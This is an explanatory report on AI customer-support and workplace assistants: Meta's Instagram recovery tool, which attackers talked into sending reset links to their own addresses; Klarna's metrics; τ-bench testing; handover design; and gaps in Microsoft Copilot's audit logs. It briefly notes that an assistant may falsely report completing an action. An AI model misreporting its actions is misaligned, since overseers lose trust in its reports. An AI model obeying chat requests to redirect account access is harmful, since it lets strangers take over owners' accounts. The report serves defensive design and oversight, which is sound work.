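Which layer failed makes no difference to someone who lost an account, because Meta ran the tool, the recovery system and the accounts and had no outside vendor to blame. When a retailer buys its agent from a vendor, the layer that failed could determine which company pays. Meta's victims also could not bring the negligent misrepresentation claim that succeeded against Air Canada, because they had not relied on anything the software told them. They would have to argue that Meta protected their accounts carelessly or broke a promise.

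According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor login. That check happened outside the conversation, so nothing typed into the chat could produce the code on the owner's phone.

### Dividing a password reset between model and code

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. For a support agent, much of that access depends on what its tools accept as input. If a password-reset tool takes both an account and an email address, the model will pass on whatever address the user typed, and only a later check can stop the reset link from going to a stranger. If the tool takes only the account, and fixed code looks up the address on file, the model cannot send the link anywhere else, whatever the user says. With this second design, Meta's assistant would not have needed the check that was missing.

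Meta has not published its new design. A safer reset could divide the work like this:

| Step | Conversational model | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Works out that the user is locked out and asks for the username | Opens a case; accepts a username and no address |
| Identity check | Explains where the one-time code will arrive | Sends the code to the contact address on file, checks the reply, and returns only "passed" or "failed" |
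| Reset | Tells the user to look for the link | Sends a short-lived link to the address on file |
| Change of contact address | Asks what happened to the old one | Alerts every old address, waits, then holds the case for an employee's approval |
| Limits | Explains why a case has paused | Counts requests per account, per address and across the whole tool |
| Reversal | Takes the owner's report of a takeover | Ends open sessions and, after a fresh identity check, restores the earlier address and username |

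Changing the email address is the hard part. Many owners need help because they can no longer open the old mailbox, so always requiring access to it would shut out the people the tool was for. Meta can instead send a message to the old address and allow perhaps three days for objections. But a lack of objections proves little, because an inactive account may have nobody reading its mail. The Obama White House account, one of those that hackers defaced, had posted nothing since 2017. (Meta disputes that this account was taken over through the support tool.) An employee should therefore look at other evidence of ownership and approve the change before it takes effect.

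A thief may also have replaced the contact address the previous day, so "old" has to mean an address that has been on the account for some time, such as a month. Because of the delay, a shop that takes its orders through Instagram would lose three days of business, which is the kind of frustration Meta built the assistant to remove. The delay seems reasonable for a change of address but unnecessary for a reset sent to an address already on file.

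Rate limits can also lock out an account's owner. In *Tell HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user described receiving about 100 password reset emails during an attack. The attackers' requests used up the account's limit, so the owner could not request a reset and got back in only through a separate process for hacked accounts. A limit should therefore pause the channel receiving too many requests and keep another one open.

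Reversing an account change can restore a username, but it can't undo the exposure of private messages, which a stranger may already have copied. The assistant should therefore keep the earlier settings so that changes can be reversed, without loosening the identity check. A hospital's telephone agent needs to make the same distinction between what can and can't be undone before it opens a patient's record to a caller.

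### Forty-four days before discovery

According to Maine's listing, the breach began on 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it. If the pace was even, about 460 accounts were affected each day, and discovery after one week would have spared about 17,000 people. The pace was probably faster towards the end, when instructions were circulating openly, so discovery after one week would probably have spared more.

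The detection delay depends on where the count starts, and Meta has said when the misuse began but not when the faulty code went live. Engadget, citing the technology news site 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. If so, the delay was at least two months, and 17 April may be only the earliest misuse that Meta could find in its records. For the victims, the delay in notification matters more. The listed notification date is 19 June, nine weeks after the breach began, although Meta had sent some victims security warnings in early June.

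A single automatic query listing every reset link the tool had sent to an address not on file at the time could have cut the delay to about a day. There should have been no such links, so the first result would have been an alarm. To run the query, Meta would have needed to log, for each reset, both the destination address and the addresses on file just before. If a log keeps only the current address, the comparison becomes impossible once a thief changes that address. The query also has to run separately from the code that sends the link, or one bug may disable both.

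Other signals were weaker but still useful. The Hacker News user's 100 emails would stand out in any count of resets per account. Thousands of usernames changed, and a long-silent account began posting political messages. In a December post quoted by Engadget, Meta wrote that its systems recognised people's usual devices and familiar locations "better than ever". A reset request from an unfamiliar device could therefore have been another signal, though it would also raise false alarms, since a locked-out owner may have a new phone. Meta's measure of success may also have been misleading, because a team that watched only the number of completed recoveries would have counted each theft as a success.

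The public learned of the attacks from the attackers. According to Krebs on Security, instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May, and anyone could see the defaced accounts. Security researchers warned about the attacks on X that weekend, and 404 Media published *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* on 1 June. In its letter, Meta says it discovered the attacks on 31 May but doesn't say how. The timing suggests that public attention prompted the discovery, though Meta's own monitoring may have detected the attacks the same day.

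The account owners probably knew before either of them. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human. Handing a conversation to a human usually helps the person in it, but here it would also have alerted Meta. If fifty people had reported in April that their passwords had changed without their knowledge, an employee would have had a pattern to investigate.

### What Meta had to disclose

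Many US states require a company to notify residents, and often the attorney general, when someone gains unauthorised access to their personal data. At the start of June, Stone declined to say how many accounts hackers had taken. By the end of that week, a Meta lawyer had disclosed the number, the period and the cause in public filings under these laws.

Notification is still a limited form of accountability. The company writes the notice itself, and no outsider has to inspect the logs. Meta's letter omits how the bug got into the code and who approved the design. The public learned of the decision to leave other products running only because reporters saw internal documents. Meta wrote that it was unaware of what, if any, personal information the intruders had accessed. It may not have kept records of what each session opened, or it may not have finished checking them five days after the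 discovery. Account owners therefore did not learn from the letter whether intruders had read their private messages, and Maine's listing shows that Meta offered no identity theft protection.

The support tool does not seem to have led to a lawsuit or regulator's penalty so far, but an older class action shows what its victims might face. In the case Law360 lists as *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Facebook users accuse Meta of letting hackers take over their accounts. William Orrick, a federal judge in California, dismissed the claims in January 2026 but allowed the users to amend them. They had identified no broken promise in Meta's terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). Orrick also ruled that those terms could not shield Meta from liability for its own conduct, according to Daily Journal's *Meta can't rely on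 terms of service to bar hacked account lawsuit* (2026). The users filed a new complaint, which Meta was still trying to have dismissed on 30 June, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026). Instagram's victims would also have to identify a promise or duty that Meta had broken, but they would already have a letter in which the company concedes that its system did not properly verify an address.

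Meta kept moving support to AI. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option* that in August the company made an AI assistant the main support option for outside developers. Dagens PS wrote in September that Meta still planned to extend AI account recovery beyond the United States and Canada. Meta does not appear to have announced that High Touch Support is back or that it has fixed the address check.

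## Klarna's support assistant: measuring quality and passing customers to people

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, handed most of its customer service chats to an AI assistant built with OpenAI. The figures it has published since then mostly cover how many chats the assistant finished and how quickly, with little information about whether its answers were right. This evidence is too thin to show whether AI can replace support staff. Commentators first cited Klarna as proof that it could, then as proof that it couldn't after chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski spoke of lower quality in 2025.

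### From 700 support staff to 850

Klarna published its first results on 27 February 2024, after a month of live use. According to the press release, published in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in 23 markets, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna reported that it did the work of 700 full-time staff, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and cut repeat inquiries by 25%. Customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected profit to improve by $40 million. OpenAI listed refunds and returns among the tasks the assistant managed.

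The figure of 700 is hard to check. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours. Divided among 700 people, that is about 600 hours each in one month, while a full-time month is about 160 hours. Chat staff often serve several customers at once, so the figure could be right. But some of the conversations may have been short exchanges that would never have reached an employee.

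In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising support, and that the result was "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. After pausing hiring for more than a year, Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could log in when they liked, and who it hoped would eventually replace the few thousand people it used through outside contractors. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, presented this as a reversal, though a company spokesperson said Klarna was still AI-first.

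Siemiatkowski later said the headlines were wrong. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, he said the assistant handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people, and that Klarna was hiring people for more demanding conversations it had previously outsourced. The monthly count was lower than at launch and the staff equivalent was higher, but the two monthly counts are not comparable because one errand may take several conversations.

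By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). In mid-2026 the staff figure was still about 850. In Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026), Siemiatkowski denied that Klarna had backtracked and said the assistant made mistakes mostly because Klarna's systems had not given it the right context. But early that year he had conceded on a podcast that there had been "too much focus on cost", as Customer Experience Dive reported.

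Late in 2026 the assistant still handled routine questions and people took the complicated ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Klarna's 17 November press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, announced the launch of a similarly named personal assistant, separate from customer support, that shops and makes bookings.

### What outsiders can confirm

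Nearly all of these numbers come from Klarna. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions, but she did not say how many had complained. She also said Klarna had laid off staff who knew the company well, whereas Siemiatkowski says the contractors moved their people to other clients, so nobody lost a job.

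Klarna's quarterly results are firmer evidence about cost. Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier, despite the $60 million in savings. Active users grew by 32% over the same year, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Klarna may well have spent less than it otherwise would have, but the accounts don't measure whether customers got correct answers.

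Some of the later figures may not be new measurements. In May 2025 a spokesperson said the assistant had improved response times by 82% and cut repeat issues by 25% since launch. Both match the launch figures, which were a fall from 11 minutes to two, or 82%, and a 25% drop in repeat issues. According to CX Foundation (2026), Klarna has deleted the original press release, so readers who want to compare the claims have to rely on copies.

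### What the four measures miss

Support managers call the share of conversations that end without reaching an employee "containment". Suppose 1,000 customers write to an assistant and 670 never reach a person. Of those, 520 get a correct answer, 90 give up, and 60 leave with a wrong answer that they believe. Containment is 67%, but the assistant has solved only 52% of the problems. The 150 customers it failed may never write again, which would make the repeat-contact figure look good too, and those who quit after a minute shorten the average chat.

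| Measure | Klarna's launch figure | Error it can miss | A check that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats handled | Two-thirds | The customer gave up | Contact a random sample of customers whose chats ended without a person |
| Time to finish | Under 2 minutes, from 11 | The answer was quick and wrong | Have an employee compare the answer with the written policy |
| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% | The customer complained to the shop or the bank instead | Search for later disputes, late fees and complaints on the same account |
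| Satisfaction | Level with people | The customer believed a wrong answer, or skipped the survey | Ask again after the refund or payment was due |

Jake Moffatt's chat with Air Canada would probably have counted as a success on all four measures. It was short, no employee took part, and Moffatt had no reason to be dissatisfied until the airline refused the refund.

Klarna's claim of equal satisfaction also doesn't account for how hard the questions are. The assistant handles easy ones, such as whether a payment has gone through, while employees handle disputes. If customers rate both equally, the assistant may be doing worse than employees would on the same easy questions. Klarna could test this by sending a random few per cent of each type of question straight to people and comparing the results.

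Reviewing closed chats by hand takes more work, and the number a company must read depends on how rare the errors are, as it does in research and healthcare. The reading seems worthwhile at Klarna's volume, since a 1% error rate across 1.3 million errands a month would affect 13,000 of them.

### Testing an agent against written policy

A company can also test an agent before customers use it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed τ-bench, the best-known public test for support agents, at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. Each task combines a customer persona, an instruction such as "change my flight to an earlier departure", and a database holding the customer's records, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, uses tools to look things up and make changes, and must follow a written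 policy. Software then compares the final database with the state that the task's writers marked as correct.

This method does not measure how polite or convincing the agent was. If the agent grants a refund that the policy forbids, the database ends up wrong, even if the simulated customer is pleased. The original test covered an airline and an online shop. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks.

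Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, that chance is *pᵏ*. An agent that is right 90% of the time would have a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so if eight customers brought the same problem, at least one would probably get the wrong outcome. At 99% per attempt, pass^8 is about 92%. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was under 25%.

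An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8 above 43%, because pass^k is averaged over tasks. For example, an agent that always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. This agent is much easier to manage than one that fails one time in ten at everything, because the company can send every task of the tenth kind to an employee. With the other agent, nobody knows in advance which customers need help. A company should therefore look at repeated runs of each task, as well as the overall score.

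Sierra has since extended the test twice. τ²-bench, from June 2025, added phone troubleshooting, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must talk them through the repair. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with a banking test and a voice test. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking test, in which the agent does not receive the policy in advance and has to find the rules among 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* gives the example of a disputed payment, for which the agent might need to find the dispute policy, work out which temporary credit applies, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue the credit in the correct order.

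| Test | What makes it hard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 2024 | Following a policy through a conversation | Under 50% for GPT-4o at launch |
| τ²-bench, airline | The same, with revised software | 80.0% for GPT-5.1, November 2026 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Guiding a customer who has tools of their own | 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| τ³-bench, banking | Finding the policy before applying it | About 25% for the best model at launch; 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026 |
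| τ³-bench, voice | Noise, accents and interruptions | 26–38% at launch |

The airline score comes from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* run, which the company uses to compare hosting providers rather than to find the best model. The telecom score comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, where several models score so close to 100% that the test can hardly distinguish them.

The banking test is closest to Klarna's business, and even the best models fail about half of it. The top three score 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a spread of less than one of its 97 tasks. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself, so its results are not strictly comparable with the 25% that Sierra measured at launch. Sierra also found that giving the agent exactly the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%. Most of the failures therefore came from misreading the rules or carrying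 them out badly, which better search would not have fixed.

The test consists of long procedures, while most of Klarna's chats concern simple questions, so the results don't mean that Klarna's assistant fails half of its customers. They suggest that a deployer should be slow to extend an assistant from simple questions to disputes because of a good containment figure.

The tests also have faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems with 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, so an agent could lose marks for following the rules. Sierra has since corrected many tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart to the test, still lists unsolvable tasks among its limitations, as well as a way of combining scores that inflates some models' results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026)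 compared real people with simulated customers on the same 165 tasks and found that they behave differently.

A check of the final database can also miss failures. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a task in the banking test succeeds when the final records match the expected ones. An agent could make every change correctly and still tell the customer something false about next month's payment. The final records might not show whether a supervisor had approved a refund in time.

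The method is still worth copying. A shop can turn each rule in its refund policy into a few test customers, write down the correct result for each, and run each one eight times. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the policy. Some test customers should have problems the agent is not allowed to solve, so the correct result is to pass the customer to a person.

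### What a handover has to carry

Suppose a customer has returned a coat and Klarna, or a company like it, still charges a late fee. The assistant cannot cancel the fee, and the customer asks for a person. A useful handover might contain the following:

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Customer asked for a person at 14:32 after the assistant twice declined to cancel the fee | Nobody can tell whether the customer asked or the software gave up |
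| Transcript | The whole chat, with the policy passages the assistant used | The customer has to repeat everything, and the employee may not know what the assistant promised |
| Actions already taken | Return found; payment reminders paused at 14:29; fee not cancelled | The employee repeats a step or assumes that someone has done it |
| Named recipient | An employee on the disputes team who may cancel fees, accepted at 14:36 | The chat waits in a queue and nobody is responsible for it |

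A summary can save the employee time, but it should come with the transcript. If the model misinterpreted the customer and also writes the summary, the employee may take its mistake as fact.

The list of actions should come from the log of tool calls, because an assistant may write that it has cancelled a fee when the request failed. The log would show the failure.

The recipient needs the authority to change the outcome. This is a practical problem for Klarna, because contractors employ many of the people who answer its customers, and it has begun to recruit support workers from among its own customers. Someone who can only read out the assistant's decision gives the customer a second refusal. Someone who can open any account is a privacy risk, so the permissions of these workers need the same care as the software's. If nobody accepts the case within a set time, the system should alert a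 manager. (When a patient reports symptoms, the handover must also state how urgent they are.)

CX Today suggests passing disputes, exceptions and complaints to a person along with the full context, and passing customers in distress to a person quickly. Some triggers should not depend on the model's judgement. Ordinary code can connect customers who press a "speak to a person" button, and can start a handover whenever the assistant refuses a refund or finds no document to support an answer, as with Cursor's device rule. The Alibaba experiment suggests handing over early.

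Handovers lower the containment rate, the share of conversations handled without a person, so a manager whose target is containment has a reason to hide the button that connects customers to an employee. Better measures would include how many customers asked for a person, how many reached one, how long they waited, and how often employees overturned the assistant's answers. If employees overturn 30% of the refusals that reach them, the company should also check refusals that customers accepted without complaint.

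### Laws that give customers a right to a person

Klarna's position on which customers can reach a person has shifted. In May 2025 its CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that there should always be a human for customers who want one. A month later, in Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*, he predicted that a real person would become "a VIP thing" that customers might pay extra for. By mid-2026 he was saying that customers who would not accept a refusal from a robot should be entitled to a human. A company can change such a promise at any time, which is one reason to make it a legal requirement.

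Spain's customer service law of December 2025, Law 10/2025, lets customers dealing with an automated system ask for a person. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as water, energy and telecoms, and gives them a year to adapt. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes, which makes it harder for companies to comply on paper while leaving callers in a queue.

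Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can obtain human intervention when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, which can include refusing credit. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for a human explanation and review of an automated assessment of whether they can repay. It also brings many buy-now-pay-later loans under EU credit rules. According to OODA Loop, Klarna's assistant originally could not tell customers why Klarna had rejected them for certain services, and the directive is meant to help customers with that question.

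The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a US Senate bill from July 2025, would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and, on request, transfer callers to a person in the United States.

The main argument for such laws is that a company may profit when customers give up. Each abandoned refund claim saves it money and improves containment, so competition may not correct the problem, particularly where customers cannot easily switch supplier. Letting customers reach a person also helps the company notice faults such as the one behind the Instagram takeovers.

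The main argument against a legal right to reach a person is cost. If one in ten of Klarna's 1.3 million monthly errands went to a person for 11 minutes, the company would need about 150 full-time staff, and probably more, since difficult cases take longer. Customers would face higher prices or longer queues. A general right also lets people with simple questions take up the time of staff whom others need more urgently. Even if the law requires a company to provide a person, that person may be badly trained or have no power to change anything.

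Limiting the right to refusals, disputed charges and complaints would avoid much of that cost. It would leave out customers who don't know they were given a wrong answer, and only the company's own checks can find them. For everyone else, the right should guarantee a person who can change the decision, and the company should record who that person was and what they decided.

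## Microsoft 365 Copilot: recording what a work assistant read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Employees use it to find, summarise and draft things from their company's files, emails and chats. Companies were paying for about 15 million seats in February 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), an article on a site for administrators. Unlike Klarna's assistant, which serves customers, Copilot is mostly used by staff, so an investigator will usually want to know which documents it opened and for whom. Microsoft records this in a log, and outsiders have twice found entries missing from it.

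### Searching with the employee's permissions

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's data, passes the relevant passages to a language model and returns an answer with references. It works with the employee's permissions, and Microsoft states that it does not return data the employee cannot access or let the model use it. For Copilot to use an encrypted file, the employee needs the right to extract its content as well as to view it.

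This arrangement spares the company from maintaining a second set of permissions for the assistant, but Copilot inherits every mistake in the first set. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. The sketch is fictional, but employees can often open far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites shared with the whole company and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a security company that sells software for monitoring agents, told John that agents had revealed sensitive information to employees in many cases, but he gave no details.

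Before assistants like Copilot, many of these files stayed private because finding them took hours. Copilot removes that protection without changing any permissions. A company therefore has to clean up its sharing settings before it turns Copilot on. It can also hide whole sites from Copilot, or label documents as confidential and add a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label.

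When Copilot acts on someone's behalf, it is also harder to tell who did what. If Brenda had opened the restructuring file herself, the log would contain an ordinary file-access event. When Copilot opens it for her, the log contains a Copilot interaction instead, so an investigator who searches only for file-access events will miss it. The Copilot entry also doesn't prove that Brenda went looking for the file, because Copilot chose which files to search. Only the question she asked Copilot can settle that, and Microsoft stores it separately from the log.

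### What the log contains and what it leaves out

According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry records the user, the time and the program in which the conversation took place. For every file, email or message that Copilot used, the entry lists an identifier, a name, a location and any sensitivity label. It also shows whether Copilot read, created or changed the item, whether the attempt succeeded and any policy that restricted it. A flag marks items in which the software detected a prompt injection. The entry can also include the model and its version, any agent involved, and whether Copilot searched the web.

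The audit log entry does not contain the conversation. A Microsoft training page describes one field as showing prompts and responses, but according to the technical documentation, that field holds only message numbers and flags. davidrobbins's *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, confirms that the audit log records that an interaction occurred, while the text is stored in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Investigators retrieve it through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting legal evidence.

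If Brenda's case were real, her employer would have to assemble the evidence from several places:

| What the employer wants to know | Where to look | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Did Copilot open the restructuring file for her? | Audit log | 180 days by default |
| What did she ask, and what did Copilot answer? | Hidden mailbox folder | Depends on the company's retention policy |
| What did the file contain that day? | A saved version, if the company set up a retention label for linked files | Depends on the label |
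| Which passage did Copilot use? | No documented field; the answer may reveal it | As long as the answer |
| Why could she open the file? | The file's sharing settings, which may have changed since | Until someone changes them |

Because audit entries and conversations are kept for different periods, a company may have one without the other. After seven months, an audit entry kept for the default period is gone, but the conversation may remain. If a policy deletes conversations after 30 days, an investigator in the third month can see that Copilot opened the file but not what Brenda asked. Messages can also outlast their limit. According to Microsoft, a message with a one-day limit can take 16 days to disappear, and a legal hold suspends deletion altogether.

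Copilot also stores "memories", details about the employee that it uses to personalise later answers. As of May 2026, retention policies and legal holds did not cover them, and deleting a conversation did not delete the memories that came from it.

### The 2025 gap in file references

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, was testing a company product that relied on the log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened the file. He reported the fault to Microsoft and later described the exchange in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

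Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, while Microsoft's case tracker still showed staff trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that it would release the full repair on 17 August. Microsoft rated the fault "important", one step below "critical", and said in a call on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reported that Korman published his account himself. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros then tested the repair independently and reported in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the file references were back in the log.

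The gap may have been old by then, since Korman later learned that Bargury had found and disclosed the same fault about a year earlier. Korman claimed that the log of any company using Copilot was probably wrong. This is harder to assess, because only Microsoft could count the affected interactions and it has not published a figure. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, describes no specific harm, but a company would have looked for harm in the same log. Digital signatures, the strongest of the integrity levels for logs, would not have helped, because they protect only the entries that exist.

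Microsoft told Korman it had stayed silent because it assigns a CVE, the public identifier for a known security flaw, when customers have to act to protect themselves, and it had repaired Copilot on its own servers. Korman first objected that this was not Microsoft's written policy, then conceded that the flaw's "important" rating made the decision consistent with that policy. He still thinks the policy is wrong.

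The rule suits faults that a software update can fix, but an update does not restore missing log entries. Suppose that in June 2025 a company investigated an employee who was leaving for a competitor, found no sign that the employee had opened the customer list, and closed the case. In August that company had to act, by reopening the case or at least no longer treating the search as proof. A hospital that had relied on the log to show who had seen patients' files was in the same position. Before the repair, Microsoft had a good reason to keep quiet, because a notice could have encouraged people to exploit the gap, but that reason no longer applied after 17 August.

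Microsoft has since told customers about a gap in their records. In a June 2026 notice, it admitted that its retention policies had not consistently covered conversations from all Copilot apps, and said that the settings had covered all supported ones since 17 June (Microsoft, 2026). That fault affected how long records were kept, not whether they existed, but customers needed the warning for the same reason.

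### Missing administrative events in Copilot Studio

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least 29 August 2025 the audit log omitted four kinds of administrative event that Microsoft's documentation listed as recorded. These were changes to how an agent checks who is using it, changes to the agent's detailed activity log, sharing an agent with other people, and publishing a new version.

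Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and had all four events working by 5 October. On 13 November Datadog told Microsoft that two of them, for changes to user checks and to the activity log, had failed again. Microsoft promised another repair for mid-January. By then, one event appeared only sometimes. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. When Datadog published its findings eight days later, the two events were still unreliable.

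The fault Korman reported could leave a company without a record of what an assistant had read, whereas this one hid who had changed an agent's rules. If the two events that again went unrecorded are missing from the log, a company may be unable to tell who opened an agent to more users or who turned off its detailed log.

An intermittent fault is also harder to confirm than a complete gap. Datadog says it followed the same procedure each time and got the events occasionally or not at all, while Microsoft's engineers saw nothing wrong. Both may have accurately reported what they saw. A customer with this fault cannot tell whether a missing entry means that nobody changed a setting.

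### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

In early 2026, Copilot had a problem with its access controls rather than its log. A company can use a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to keep Copilot away from emails labelled confidential. When the rule works, Copilot tells the employee that it has found a relevant message but cannot disclose the contents. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed this to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

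Knutsson, in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, dates the start of the fault to 21 January, but customers first complained that day, so it probably began earlier. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations it affected. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked for a report on whether the error had always been there, and wondered how testing had missed it when Sent Items is an obvious folder to check.

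Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That seems to be true, since the emails were in the employee's own mailbox and the employee had written them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) adds that Copilot presumably saw whole threads, including messages from other people, but the employee could read those too.

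Microsoft 365 for IT Pros accepted that the exposure of drafts mattered less but still objected that "a policy is a policy". The objection is stronger than it sounds, because Copilot never returns what an employee cannot open. A rule that excludes confidential emails from Copilot can therefore only affect emails the employee is allowed to open, and it would have no purpose if that permission made a breach harmless. Companies adopt these rules because they don't want an AI system to process certain text, such as legal advice or personnel matters, whoever is asking. Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact". The access controls did hold, but the DLP rule did not do what customers had set it to do.

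The practical harm was probably small, but each answer that quoted a confidential email would have left another copy of the quoted text in the hidden mailbox folder.

Affected companies may have been able to find the breaches themselves. The log stores each item's label and whether Copilot succeeded in reading it, so a company could search for successful reads of items with forbidden labels, which should never occur. The search works only if the log recorded those labels correctly and the entries haven't expired. With the default retention, entries from 21 January expired around 20 July.

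In this case, employees and administrators noticed the fault before any such search found it. Since November 2026, when a rule blocks Copilot, the message on the employee's screen can link to the company's own explanation (Redmond 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). This small change could help people notice such faults again, because someone who knows the rule is more likely to notice when Copilot breaks it.

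### Testing a log that the vendor writes

Meta controlled both its support tool and the records of what the tool did. To account for its employees' use of data, a company using Copilot has to rely on a log that Microsoft designs, writes and repairs. The company can't inspect the code that creates the entries, but it can check whether an action it has just taken appears in the log.

Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, suggests starting with one harmless test prompt. The administrator then checks whether auditing is on, whether the company's systems are set to keep the text, whether the investigator has permission to read it, and whether Microsoft documents the gap as normal. For example, Microsoft documents that prompts and responses do not appear for employees without a mailbox in its cloud. This procedure distinguishes a broken log from a badly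 configured one, which is the customer's responsibility.

An administrator could test the log each month with a test account and a few invented documents, one of them with a confidential label. The administrator would use the account to ask Copilot ordinary questions about the documents, in every program that staff use, and to change the settings of a test agent. The administrator would then wait a day, as Datadog did, because entries can arrive late, and compare the log with a list of what the account did. The comparison should cover the fields as well as the number of entries, because in 2025 the file reference was missing.

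One test of each kind is not enough to find an intermittent fault. If a log drops 5% of its entries at random, 20 test prompts have a 64% chance of revealing at least one gap, and 60 prompts have a 95% chance. Some faults affect only certain programs or kinds of file, and repeating the same prompt does little to find them, so the prompts also need to vary. Even then, Korman's experience suggests that planned tests can miss a fault that someone finds by accident.

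After the 2025 repair, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros found that the copy of a conversation in the mailbox also seemed to list the files Copilot had consulted. A company could therefore also check real use by comparing the two records for a sample of conversations and investigating any file that appears in only one. Microsoft writes both records, so the same error could affect both, though it would not necessarily do so.

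Tests reveal faults only from the day testing begins. For earlier periods, the customer depends on the vendor, which may be the only one that knows when a fault started. A useful notice from the vendor gives the dates, the programs affected, the missing events or fields, and any other record that could fill the gap. The company can then mark the period in its own files, so that an investigator two years later does not mistake an empty search result for evidence that nothing happened.

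### How much of an employee's conversation to keep

A full record would be easier to audit, but people put things in prompts that they would not put in a memo. A manager may ask how to dismiss someone, and an employee may ask about an illness. Microsoft tells employees that it logs their prompts and responses and that their IT administrator can view them, but many probably start typing without reading that notice.

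Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* defends keeping the text out of the general audit log, which many administrators can read. If the log included the text, an attacker who took over one of their accounts could steal company secrets. Splunk's argument is more credible because the company sells log analysis software and would presumably gain from fuller logs.

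The text would protect Brenda, though, because her question about goals would show that she had not gone looking for the restructuring plan. With file references alone, an employer might suspect her of snooping. Investigators also need the text to find out whether an employee passed on something confidential. Since January 2026, a Microsoft tool has let them search Copilot conversations together with emails and documents, and link the results to audit logs, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft brings AI-powered investigations to security teams* (2026).

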